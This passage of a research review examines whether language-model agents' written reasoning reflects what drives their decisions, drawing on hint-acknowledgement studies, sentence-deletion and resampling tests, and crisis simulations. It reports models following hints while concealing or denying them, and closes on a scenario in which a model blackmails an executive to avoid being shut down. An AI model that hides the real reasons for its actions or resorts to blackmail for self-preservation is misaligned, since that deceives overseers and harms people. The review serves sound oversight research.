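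The models chose one of those moves between 39 and 53 percent of the time. A random player would have done so about 36 to 38 percent of the time, because the games offered few options and several were often equally good. In situations where a model's moves varied with the state of the game, two models beat chance by 17 and 19 percentage points, and the third, OLMo, was 4 points below it. Kingston and colleagues recommend reporting the chance level next to any such figure. They also caution that their two queries described the opponent differently, so some of the gap may come from the prompts.

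The same correction changes the meaning of a result in *PaperGuide* (2026), which gave 7-billion-parameter models the scores needed to pick the best of three options. When an ordinary Qwen model had worked out the right answer, it chose that option 41.6 percent of the time. A version trained to read research papers did so 50.3 percent of the time. Random choice would have produced 33 percent, so the ordinary model's correct reasoning seems to have had little influence on its choice.

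Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested larger models in repeated games with two options. They decoded the model's belief about its opponent from its internal activity and worked out the best reply to that belief. In about 95 percent of games, that reply would have earned more than the model's actual play, and beliefs that the model stated in words showed the same pattern. However, they instructed the model to answer with only a single letter when choosing a move, so the gap is between what a model can report when asked and what it does without writing anything first.

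Writing out its reasoning may narrow the gap between an agent's beliefs and its actions. In the grid-world experiments of *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the agent's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better after it had reasoned than before, although it still sometimes walked into a wall whose presence it could correctly report. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that a model's final move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas usually matched the belief about its opponent that had formed during its trace. The link mattered less when the best reply was to defect, which the model tended to do anyway when it was unsure. When a model takes an action out of habit, agreement between the action and the stated reasons is weak evidence that the reasons led to it.

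*M3-BENCH* (2026) compared models with human players across 24 games that mix cooperation and competition. The best models sometimes got better results than people, but people were considerably more consistent in what they did, thought and said.

### Using the check in a crisis simulation

The check can still work in a border crisis, where there are no pot odds and no agreed correct action, because it compares the agent's choice with the agent's own rule. But the agent has to state a rule, and most reasoning text in crisis simulations doesn't contain one.

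In one of Payne's nuclear crises, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and issued a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. Payne takes this as self-awareness that failed to produce restraint. However, Claude hadn't said that such doubts should lead it to hold back, so the threat didn't contradict what it wrote. In another game, Gemini suspected that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. This was also consistent, because a leader can think a strike is possible and a threat more likely.

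Other sentences in the same study are easy to check. Claude once wrote that it was escalating "significantly above my predicted opponent action". Anyone with the log can see whether the action was higher than the forecast.

A designer can make more of the text checkable by asking for labelled lines, as Wang did. Corland's agent might write:

> Chance that Vesk crosses the river this week: 0.30
>
> Rule: propose talks below 0.20, reinforce from 0.20 to 0.60, strike above 0.60
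>
> Decision: reinforce the border

Here the decision follows from the estimate and the rule. If the agent had ordered a strike, an analyst could record a contradiction without judging whether a strike was wise.

What a contradiction between an agent's rule and its action means depends on who wrote the rule. Wang dictated the rule to the agents, so a broken rule was partly a failure to follow instructions. If an agent writes its own rule in the same turn as its decision, it can choose thresholds to suit the decision. It is better to ask for the rule before the first briefing and hold the agent to it for the rest of the run.

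Ordinary prose needs a looser standard. In the Corland passage from the fourth turn, the agent rejects a protest and a strike and gives a reason for reinforcing the border, but no reason against proposing talks. Its reasons therefore permit the decision without requiring it. An analyst can label each decision as required, permitted or contradicted by the text, and should count only contradictions as failures. The analyst should also compare the results with chance, because if the reasons rule out two of the four options, an agent that chose at random would avoid a contradiction half the time.

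Reading thousands of passages this way is slow, so researchers may want to automate it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used recurring phrases to sort agents' private reasoning into four strategic logics, such as acting first as a precaution or preserving trust. Such rules are easy to inspect and repeat, but they have the same weakness as Wang's phrase search, since an agent may mention trust only to dismiss it. Someone should read a sample of the passages to see how often that happens.

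The direction of any contradictions is worth recording. An agent that repeatedly states a rule for striking and then holds back is probably more cautious than a reader of its text would expect, while one that strikes when its rule isn't met is more dangerous. As with Haiku's raises, the analyst also has to count how many chances the agent had to make each kind of error.

### Text that fits a decision already made

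Payne designed the phases of the simulation partly to find out whether the models' stated reasons inform their decisions "or merely accompany them". Consistency between the reasons and the action can't show which, because Corland's agent could decide to follow the army chief first, then write that the chance of a crossing is 0.30, apply its rule correctly and still pass both checks.

A failed check is stronger evidence than a passed one. Haiku's call with an equity of 0.42 broke the rule it had just written down, so that rule didn't produce the call. When a check passes, the stated reasons could explain the decision, but so could anything in the briefing that the written reasoning doesn't mention.

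## Testing for influences that the text leaves out

If the text never mentions an army chief, finding out whether he affected the decision requires an *input test*, in which someone changes his advice and checks whether the orders change.

### Changing one feature of the briefing

An analyst who suspects that the army chief influenced the agent's decision in the fourth turn of the Corland crisis can test this by changing only the chief's recommendation in the saved prompt. The analyst runs the turn many times with each version and counts how often the agent picks each of its four options. If the counts differ by more than chance would explain, the recommendation influenced the decision. The analyst then reads the passages from the original version to see whether the recommendation appears there as a reason for the decision.

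*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points out that the edits that change a model's answers may not be the ones a person would expect, so guessing which edits matter can't replace the reruns.

Deleting a detail from the briefing may not remove its influence, because the agent can sometimes infer it from the rest of the text. Suppose the analyst deletes the army chief's recommendation, but the briefing still mentions that the general staff has drafted orders for the reserve brigade. The agent can infer what the army chief wants, and the test will miss his influence. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes the same problem with personal details, where a model may infer a person's race from their name after the experimenter has removed the stated race. Replacing a detail is usually safer than removing it, because the model then has an explicit value to use. In this example, the analyst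 could have the army chief recommend talks instead.

### A deadline in two hundred runs

Suppose the analyst next tests a deadline. In 100 runs, the briefing adds that an allied fleet protecting Corland will leave on Friday. In another 100, the fleet has no departure date.

| Runs | Strike | Other action |
|---|---:|---:|
| No deadline | 20 | 80 |
| Deadline, mentioned in the text | 45 | 40 |
| Deadline, not mentioned | 5 | 10 |

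The deadline raises the number of strikes from 20 to 50. By Fisher's exact test, a gap that large would occur less than 1 time in 10,000 if the deadline had no effect. Of the 50 strike passages, 45 mention Friday, which also seems to confirm the effect.

The agent mentions the Friday deadline in 90 percent of the passages from runs in which it strikes, and in 80 percent (40 of 50) of those from runs in which it does something else. A gap this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if mentioning the deadline had nothing to do with striking. The agent seems to mention Friday mostly because it is in the briefing.

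If the deadline never deterred the agent from striking, it caused about 30 of the 50 strikes, and the other 20 or so would have happened anyway. The passages don't show which strikes the deadline caused. A reader who attributed a strike to the deadline whenever the passage mentioned it would count 45, about 15 too many, and could not detect the error without the 100 runs that had no deadline.

It helps a little to count a factor only when the agent gives it as a reason. An agent that writes "The fleet leaves on Friday" is only repeating its briefing, while one that writes "we must strike before the fleet leaves" is giving the deadline as a reason. But an agent could write the second sentence even if it would have struck without the deadline.

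A better approach is to test many features and check whether the text mentions the influential ones more often than the others. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) scores this with the Correlational Counterfactual Test, which measures how far changing each feature shifts the model's probabilities and correlates that shift with whether the explanation mentions the feature. The size of the shift is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all options. If the deadline raises the probability of a strike by 0.3 and no other option becomes more likely, the distance is 0.3. An agent scores about zero if it mentions influential and uninfluential features equally often, even if it writes long explanations.

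An older faithfulness score can be high simply because few changes flip the answer. A change counts as a failure only if it flips the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, and the score is the share of all changes tried that are not failures. If 5 out of 100 changes flip the answer and the explanations mention none of them, the score is still 0.95. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports how often the explanation mentions the change when the answer flips.

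### Hints in exam questions

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice exams, where researchers can easily plant a hint and check whether the model follows it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) began this line of work. In one of their tests, as Barez and colleagues recount, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose a wrong answer because it fit the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

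Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning traces. They planted six types of hint and used what has become the usual measure:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{influenced runs whose text acknowledges the hint}}{\text{influenced runs}}$$

A run usually counts as influenced by a hint if the model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of such runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions, because the traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

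In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a worded hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

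DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge model used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Quoting an acknowledgement rate without the wording of the hint and the judge's instructions therefore leaves out much of what produced it.

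Young also counted acknowledgements in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent only the passages without a match to a panel of three judge models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| "You previously chose this answer" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
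| The answer appears in a metadata tag | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row has the same problem as Friday's deadline. Almost every passage mentions the professor, but the judge found that only about half rely on the professor's opinion. This row and the one above it are also the closest to a crisis briefing, in which advisers give opinions and an agent has its own earlier moves to stay consistent with.

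Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that rewording the judge's instructions shifted all models' rates by similar amounts, so comparisons between models would still be reliable. But Young's results show that a model's rank can depend on the scoring method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the phrase search and panel, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4.

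Someone who saved only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements. A cruder keyword count found them in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know, but it may arise because the final answer to an exam question can be very short.

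Whether a hint is harmful or helpful may also affect whether a model mentions it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If that holds for agents, they are more likely to omit an army chief's sound advice from their written reasoning than an obvious attempt to mislead them.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

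Some answers change between runs even without a hint. Young compared each hinted run with a single unhinted one, so if a model's answer varied between two options by chance, the change could be counted as the hint's influence.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, correct for this by subtracting how often the model picks the hinted option when there is no hint:

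$$\Delta = \text{share of runs that follow the hint without acknowledging it} - \text{share of unhinted runs that pick the same option}$$

The tests covered eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model got 60 science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, so that it had less reason to rely on a hint. The simplest hint put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. All eleven models chose that answer more often than they did without the hint, and Δ ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Newer models evidently still follow hints without disclosing it, although this mostly disappeared when the model had to work out the hint in writing.

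If the judge read a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning instead of the trace, some of the omissions behind the model's figure may be things that the trace mentioned but the summary left out.

The correction assumes that a model which picks the hinted option by chance won't mention the hint. That is reasonable for a stray tag but not for a deadline. In the Corland runs with a Friday deadline, the agent chose to strike without mentioning Friday 5 percent of the time. It chose to strike in 20 percent of the runs without a deadline, so Δ is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. Δ is negative because the formula subtracts all the chance strikes from the unmentioned group, even though the agent probably mentioned Friday in most of them. For features that an agent routinely mentions, it is more informative to compare how often it mentions influential and uninfluential ones.

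Dhoot and colleagues also separate how often a model follows a hint from how often it hides doing so. Gemini 3 Flash followed the simple hint most often but ranked in the middle for concealment. In the open model OLMo-3, the two moved in opposite directions during training. After training on example responses, the model followed hints most often, but it frequently wrote that it was giving in to the planted answer. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses to others, it followed fewer hints and tended to construct its own argument for the planted answer. A developer could report the later version as an improvement because it is harder to influence, even though the remaining influence is harder to spot in its text. These results come from one family of models, and other training methods may have different effects.

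### Biases that nobody planted

A planted answer key is unusual in an exam, and a model might be more open about ordinary influences. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests for hidden influences without planting any. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second reverses the first, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?". A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself.

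Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers when asked to compare the locations of the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these 126 runs, it argued that "south" means little for places on different continents instead of comparing hemispheres. Either argument looks acceptable when read alone.

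To rule out ordinary inconsistency, Arcuschin and colleagues generated ten responses to each question and flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across similar questions, and the error had to be in that direction. They flagged 13.5 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. When they generated many more responses for the eight models with the lowest rates, 76 percent of the flagged pairs still met these criteria.

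These percentages can't be compared with the much higher ones for hints. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, most of which may have involved no hidden bias, whereas the acknowledgement rate is calculated only from runs that a hint had changed. The models are also old by now, so the study is better evidence that influences the researchers didn't plant exist than of how common they are today.

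The cause is less certain than with a planted hint. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the answer might then really follow from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues think a bias towards yes or no is more likely, partly because models often changed a fact, such as a film's release date, between the two versions of a question in a way that supported giving the same answer to both. They call this evidence preliminary.

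The method also works quite well for a crisis simulation. An analyst can swap the countries' names throughout the briefing without changing the military situation. If Corland's agent strikes much more often than Vesk's agent in the same position, and both write only about bridging equipment, something connected with the names is affecting the decision without being mentioned. Reversing the order of the options in the prompt would test whether order also affects the decision.

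### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava got similar results but dispute what they mean. They gave hints to three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each hint was a professor's opinion, a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares marking the answers. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80 percent of the texts influenced by the hint did not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava consider these texts incomplete rather than unfaithful.

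To support this, they put the texts that had failed the hint test through two other tests. The first replaces the whole text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Over 20 percent of the texts passed it in many settings, and up to 60 percent did in one. The second trains the model to forget a single written step and checks whether its direct answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way contained a step whose removal changed the direct answer.

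That is good evidence that the texts contribute to the answers. It doesn't show that the hint test was wrong, because a text can contribute to an answer and still omit the main reason the model favored that answer.

Their next measure, *faithful@k*, is the chance that at least one of $k$ influenced runs mentions the hint. If $n$ runs were influenced and $c$ of them mention it,

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

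When the prompt included the professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava think the rise from one run to sixteen suggests that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They attribute this incompleteness partly to tight length limits, though the experiment sampled more texts rather than longer ones.

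The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because faithful@k can never fall as $k$ grows. If 4 of 20 influenced runs mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20 and faithful@10 is 0.96, even though the other 16 runs omit it. If the mention rate were only 13 percent on every question, faithful@16 would still be about 0.9.

Zaman and Srivastava answer a similar objection by arguing that the score must detect a real difference between hints, because it barely rose for the tag and the black squares. It does, but the difference is that small models sometimes mention a professor and almost never mention the tag or the squares, which the plain mention rate also shows. Their judge model was also unreliable, since only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. They repeated the other two comparisons on texts with none of the hint's words, and the results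 held. But this doesn't remove the problem of judge errors for faithful@k, where one false alarm in sixteen texts is enough to count as a success.

The measure is still useful. If Corland's agent mentions the army chief in one run out of ten, an analyst who reads thirty runs will probably learn that the chief's influence on the agent's decisions is worth testing.

The strongest part of their case is the *mediation analysis*, which splits a hint's effect into the part that goes directly to the answer and the part that passes through the text. Let $x$ be the question without the hint and $x_h$ the question with it, let $c$ and $c_h$ be the texts the model writes in each case, and let $p_h$ be the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

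$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right],$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right].$$

To measure the indirect effect for Corland, a researcher can take the passage that the agent wrote after seeing the army chief's advice and paste it after a briefing without the advice. If the agent then reinforces the border more often, the passage has carried some of the chief's influence, even though it doesn't mention him.

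When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, though it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. When the hint was the metadata tag, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger. The text that Qwen-3-32B, a bigger reasoning model, wrote after seeing the tag lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

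However, motivated reasoning would produce the same pattern. A model might read the professor's opinion, build a one-sided case for that answer, and then choose the answer because of that case. The indirect effect would be large, but a reader would still mistakenly believe that the arguments came before the preference for that answer. Barez and colleagues call such cases "actively misleading" and reserve "lossy, not false" for shortcuts like the one Claude used to add 36 and 59. They also acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

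Models sometimes falsely deny an influence rather than just leaving it out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question and then used one. An analyst should count these denials separately from omissions, because lack of space can't excuse a false denial.

### When an analyst needs every influence

An analyst who still wants to rely on the reasons given in an incomplete passage can check them with an input test too, for example by replacing the bridging equipment with something harmless, such as field kitchens.

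That checks only the reasons in the text, but an official may need to know everything that could influence the agent. Suppose an adversary can get false advice into the briefing through the army chief. An official who has read a hundred passages about bridges will not think to guard against this, whether the passages were unfaithful or incomplete. Jia and colleagues show how such an omission can develop in training. As they trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75 percent of the time, it increasingly followed the wrong hints too, while its text seldom mentioned them. They classify this as a failure of completeness, though a user would still have received wrong answers without warning.

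Zaman and Srivastava suggest measuring and intervening on particular factors when a model's users can specify which ones concern them. In a crisis simulation, that means choosing the features before the runs begin, testing each one, and publishing the change in decisions next to the mention rate. An acknowledgement rate of 100 percent for the deadline would not show whether the army chief affects decisions. Testing the two separately can also miss an influence that appears only when both are in the briefing.

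## Testing whether the text changes the decision

A text intervention changes the passage that the agent wrote before choosing but, unlike an input test, keeps the briefing the same. If the agent then picks a different order, something in the original passage helped produce the first one.

The table lists the main interventions, roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What the analyst does | If the order changes | If it stays the same |
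|---|---|---|
| Cuts the passage short and asks for the order | The rest of the passage mattered, or the interruption did | The agent had already settled, or could manage without the rest |
| Deletes one sentence | The agent was using that sentence | The agent ignored it, or found the same point elsewhere |
| Inserts an error and lets the agent continue | The agent acts on what it reads | The agent ignored the error, or noticed and corrected it |
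| Rewords the passage | The wording had an effect of its own | The meaning was probably enough |
| Regenerates the passage from one sentence many times | That sentence shifts the chances of each order | The sentence made little difference on average |

An outsider can't edit a reasoning trace that the provider withholds, so these tests need either an open-weight model or a prompted rationale.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

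Most of these tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning was short, averaging four sentences. The researchers cut off each text after every sentence in turn, asked for an answer immediately, and recorded how often it differed from the answer after the full text. In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence and the original model continued from there.

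Four of the eight question sets show the range of results. The first two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Question set | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
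| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The same model evidently relied on its text for algebra and hardly at all for easy science. The LogiQA row is the most useful for a crisis simulation. Reasoning barely improved accuracy there, yet it often changed the model's answer. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the text affects decisions. Most crisis decisions have no correct answer to score, but a test can still measure whether the text changes them.

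In one test of inserted mistakes, an algebra question described an invented population in which 30 percent of people own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied these figures to get 7.2 percent. After the researchers used another model to change 24 to 20 in the written reasoning, the original model calculated 6 percent, found that this wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. It was clearly using the written figures. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model that reads carefully may notice the mistake and correct it.

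The exact wording of a model's reasoning could carry useful information that a reader wouldn't see. Lanham and colleagues had a model paraphrase the reasoning and found that accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests the wording carried no such information. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This didn't help the model they tested, although later researchers found tasks where dots do help.

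Larger models depended less on their text in most of the question sets, and Lanham and colleagues described that text as less faithful. "Less necessary" would be a safer description, because a model that can answer an easy question without writing anything will give the same answer when the text is cut. The text may still correctly report why the model chose that answer. Lanham and colleagues grant that reasoning written after the answer was settled can be faithful.

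A model can also become less confident in its answer without changing it. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted individual reasoning steps and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. In three families of models working on grammar, logic and arithmetic, steps beyond the first 70 to 85 percent of the text had little or negative effect on the answer. If agents behave similarly, their closing sentences, which are often the most quotable, are the weakest evidence of how they decided.

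Measuring confidence may not work for agents, though. *Why2Speak* tested models that had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation, and found that the probability of the chosen action was close to one whether the reasoning was intact, corrupted or missing. In such cases, the measured change in confidence is near zero for every sentence, including those that affect the decision.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

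In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied the deletion test to 16 recent models. They asked a model to reason through a question step by step, deleted one sentence of the reasoning, and asked for the answer again, given the question and the remaining sentences. *Step necessity* is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a step necessity of 1.7 percent on 486 medical exam questions. It answered 93 percent of them correctly and wrote about six sentences per question.

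Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like this "decorative". In their opening example, a model works through a patient's symptoms in eleven steps, one of which is a raised count of a type of white blood cell. They point out that deleting the blood count step would almost never change the answer. But the eleventh step names the diagnosis and gives the answer as B, so if that step stays in the text, the model only has to read the answer there.

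Even without such a line, worked solutions tend to repeat themselves. Suppose a model writes, "12 × 4 = 48. 48 − 6 = 42. The answer is 42." Whichever sentence the analyst deletes, 42 still appears in another. This probably explains some of the results for DeepSeek-V3.2, which gained 55 percentage points in school mathematics from writing out its reasoning but had a step necessity of only 4 percent. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of such text helps and its content doesn't. The deletion test can't establish that the content doesn't help, because most of it remains after each deletion.

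The model can also still see the question, so if the removed sentence gave a patient's blood count, the model can find the count there. The low figure for Claude therefore shows that removing any one sentence of its reasoning rarely changes its answer, but not that Claude makes no use of its reasoning.

Some of the high figures are doubtful as well. When OpenAI's o4-mini labelled film reviews as positive or negative, deleting a sentence of its reasoning changed the label 88 percent of the time. But given the review and only one sentence of that reasoning, it returned its original label 1.6 percent of the time, while guessing would have done so about half the time. Blank or unreadable answers, which the scoring would have counted as changes, seem a likelier cause of these figures than careful reasoning about every sentence. Basu and Chakraborty had already found one such fault in a news-sorting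 task, where Claude's step necessity fell from 73 to 3.5 percent after they corrected the program that extracted answers. Anyone running this test on an agent should count missing orders separately from changed ones.

Step necessity also depends heavily on the task. For short reviews that Basu and Chakraborty wrote with a single clue, such as one negative word, Claude's step necessity was 3 percent. For reviews with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, it was 35 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 8 to 28 percent. Most crisis briefings contain reasons for and against each option, so the medical result may understate how much an agent's sentences matter when it responds to one.

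### Either of two reasons is enough

A redundant reason is easy to mistake for an idle one. Suppose that Corland's agent receives a long briefing and acts on the points it has written down:

> Vesk has brought bridging equipment, which an exercise would not need. It has also cancelled all army leave, which it did not do before last year's exercise. Decision: reinforce the border.

The analyst removes the last sentence, which reveals the answer, and then deletes one or both of the other two. The agent chooses 100 times for each version.

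| Reasons left in the passage | Reinforce | Propose talks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bridging equipment and leave | 96 | 4 |
| Leave only | 95 | 5 |
| Bridging equipment only | 94 | 6 |
| Neither | 12 | 88 |

Deleting either of the passage's two reasons has almost no effect on the decision, so a test that deletes one sentence at a time gives the passage a step necessity of about zero. But deleting both reasons reverses the usual decision. The passage therefore largely determines the decision, and either reason is enough to support it without the other.

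Basu and Chakraborty anticipate this objection and try to rule it out with a bound. If a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, they argue, deleting one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so that

$$\text{necessity} \le \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}}.$$

GPT-5.4 had a step necessity of 0.1 percent on film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty's inequality implies that there are at most 1,000 separate routes, but they read it as requiring at least 1,000, which would be absurd for a one-line review. Two routes are compatible with a necessity of 0.1 percent, or of zero, as in Corland, so their argument does not answer the redundancy objection.

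Deleting several sentences at once can reveal an effect that deleting them one at a time misses. A ten-sentence passage has 45 pairs, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. It is easier to group the sentences by the reason they give, delete whole groups, and finally delete all the groups.

Now suppose that the agent had reinforced the border about 96 times in every row, including the last. The passage might have nothing to do with the decision, or the agent might have gone back to the briefing and found the bridging equipment there. To tell these apart, the analyst has to remove the two facts from the briefing as well as the passage. If the agent then proposes talks, the facts influenced it and the passage gave the right reasons, even though writing them down made no difference. That is enough for an official who wants to know what Corland's agent responds to.

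### Regenerating from a chosen sentence

Deleting a sentence from the reasoning leaves text that the model might never have produced. *Resampling* avoids this problem by keeping the text up to a certain point and having the model write the rest many times. The analyst then compares the final decisions.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a version of this for mathematics. They took a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters and generated 100 continuations from each sentence of its reasoning. To measure how much a sentence $S$ matters, they compared the answers $A$ after continuations that kept it with those after continuations that put something of a different meaning in its place:

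$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\big\|\, p(A \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the distribution of answers and grows as the two distributions move apart.

In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that five digits at four binary digits each make 20. This is wrong, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that the model's chance of success fell between the sixth and twelfth sentences and then jumped at the thirteenth. Cutting the text off there and requiring an immediate answer, as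 in the 2023 test, misses the jump, because the model has chosen a better method but hasn't yet carried it out.

Across ten problems, sentences that made a plan or revisited earlier work mattered more than the calculations, which often followed routinely from the plan. In a crisis, the equivalent might be a dull sentence like "First consider what Vesk is afraid of". Someone picking quotations would probably skip it, even if it did more to prevent a strike than the eloquent reasons after it.

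Bogdan and colleagues say their method doesn't yet fully handle cases where several causes are each sufficient. In the Corland passage, without the sentence about bridges, the agent could still reinforce the border because of the cancelled leave. It could also write about the bridges again two sentences later.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem. The researchers replace a sentence, check whether its content reappears, and resample again if it does. They call the number of attempts needed to remove the content the sentence's *resilience*. They measure the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the content never reappears.

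They also compared resampling with hand-editing. In a scenario where models often resorted to blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or second thoughts. Some were handwritten, some came from other models or other runs, and some were resampled from the same model at that point in its reasoning. The first three kinds had little effect on the blackmail rate, while the resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Models continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there after about a quarter of the handwritten sentences, but after only 11 percent of the resampled ones.

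An analyst who writes "But a strike would be immoral" into the middle of a logistics paragraph may therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the agent's text doesn't influence its decision. Tests that insert mistakes written by another model may mislead in the same way. Still, a model has no record of who wrote a sentence apart from the words themselves, so the same words in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote them. A resampled sentence must be more effective because of its wording. It may introduce a specific new plan where the handwritten one raises only a vague doubt, which could explain some of the gap that Macar and colleagues found.

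The text's influence can also be spread across many sentences. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a hint that its reasoning never mentioned, then put more and more of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, and no single sentence accounted for the increase. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, but the gradual pattern is another reason why testing sentences one at a time can miss the effect of a whole passage.

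This takes a lot of computation. Each side in Payne's nuclear crises wrote about 1,200 words a turn, or perhaps 60 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence would mean 6,000 for one side's turn. Macar and colleagues used a design that needs less computation to study how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants. They generated 500 texts for each version of a CV, regenerated only once from each sentence, and averaged the effect over groups of similar sentences. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified pushed the model towards rejection. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. In Payne's crises, counting which phrases accompany a strike would make sentences of this kind look decisive.

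### Does a stated wish to survive lead to blackmail?

These methods have come closest to testing an agent's harmful choice in the blackmail scenario. A model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. Alex learns from its inbox that the firm will wipe it at 5 p.m., that only Kyle Johnson, the new technology chief, can stop this, and that Johnson is having an affair. Many models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which readers naturally take as the motive.

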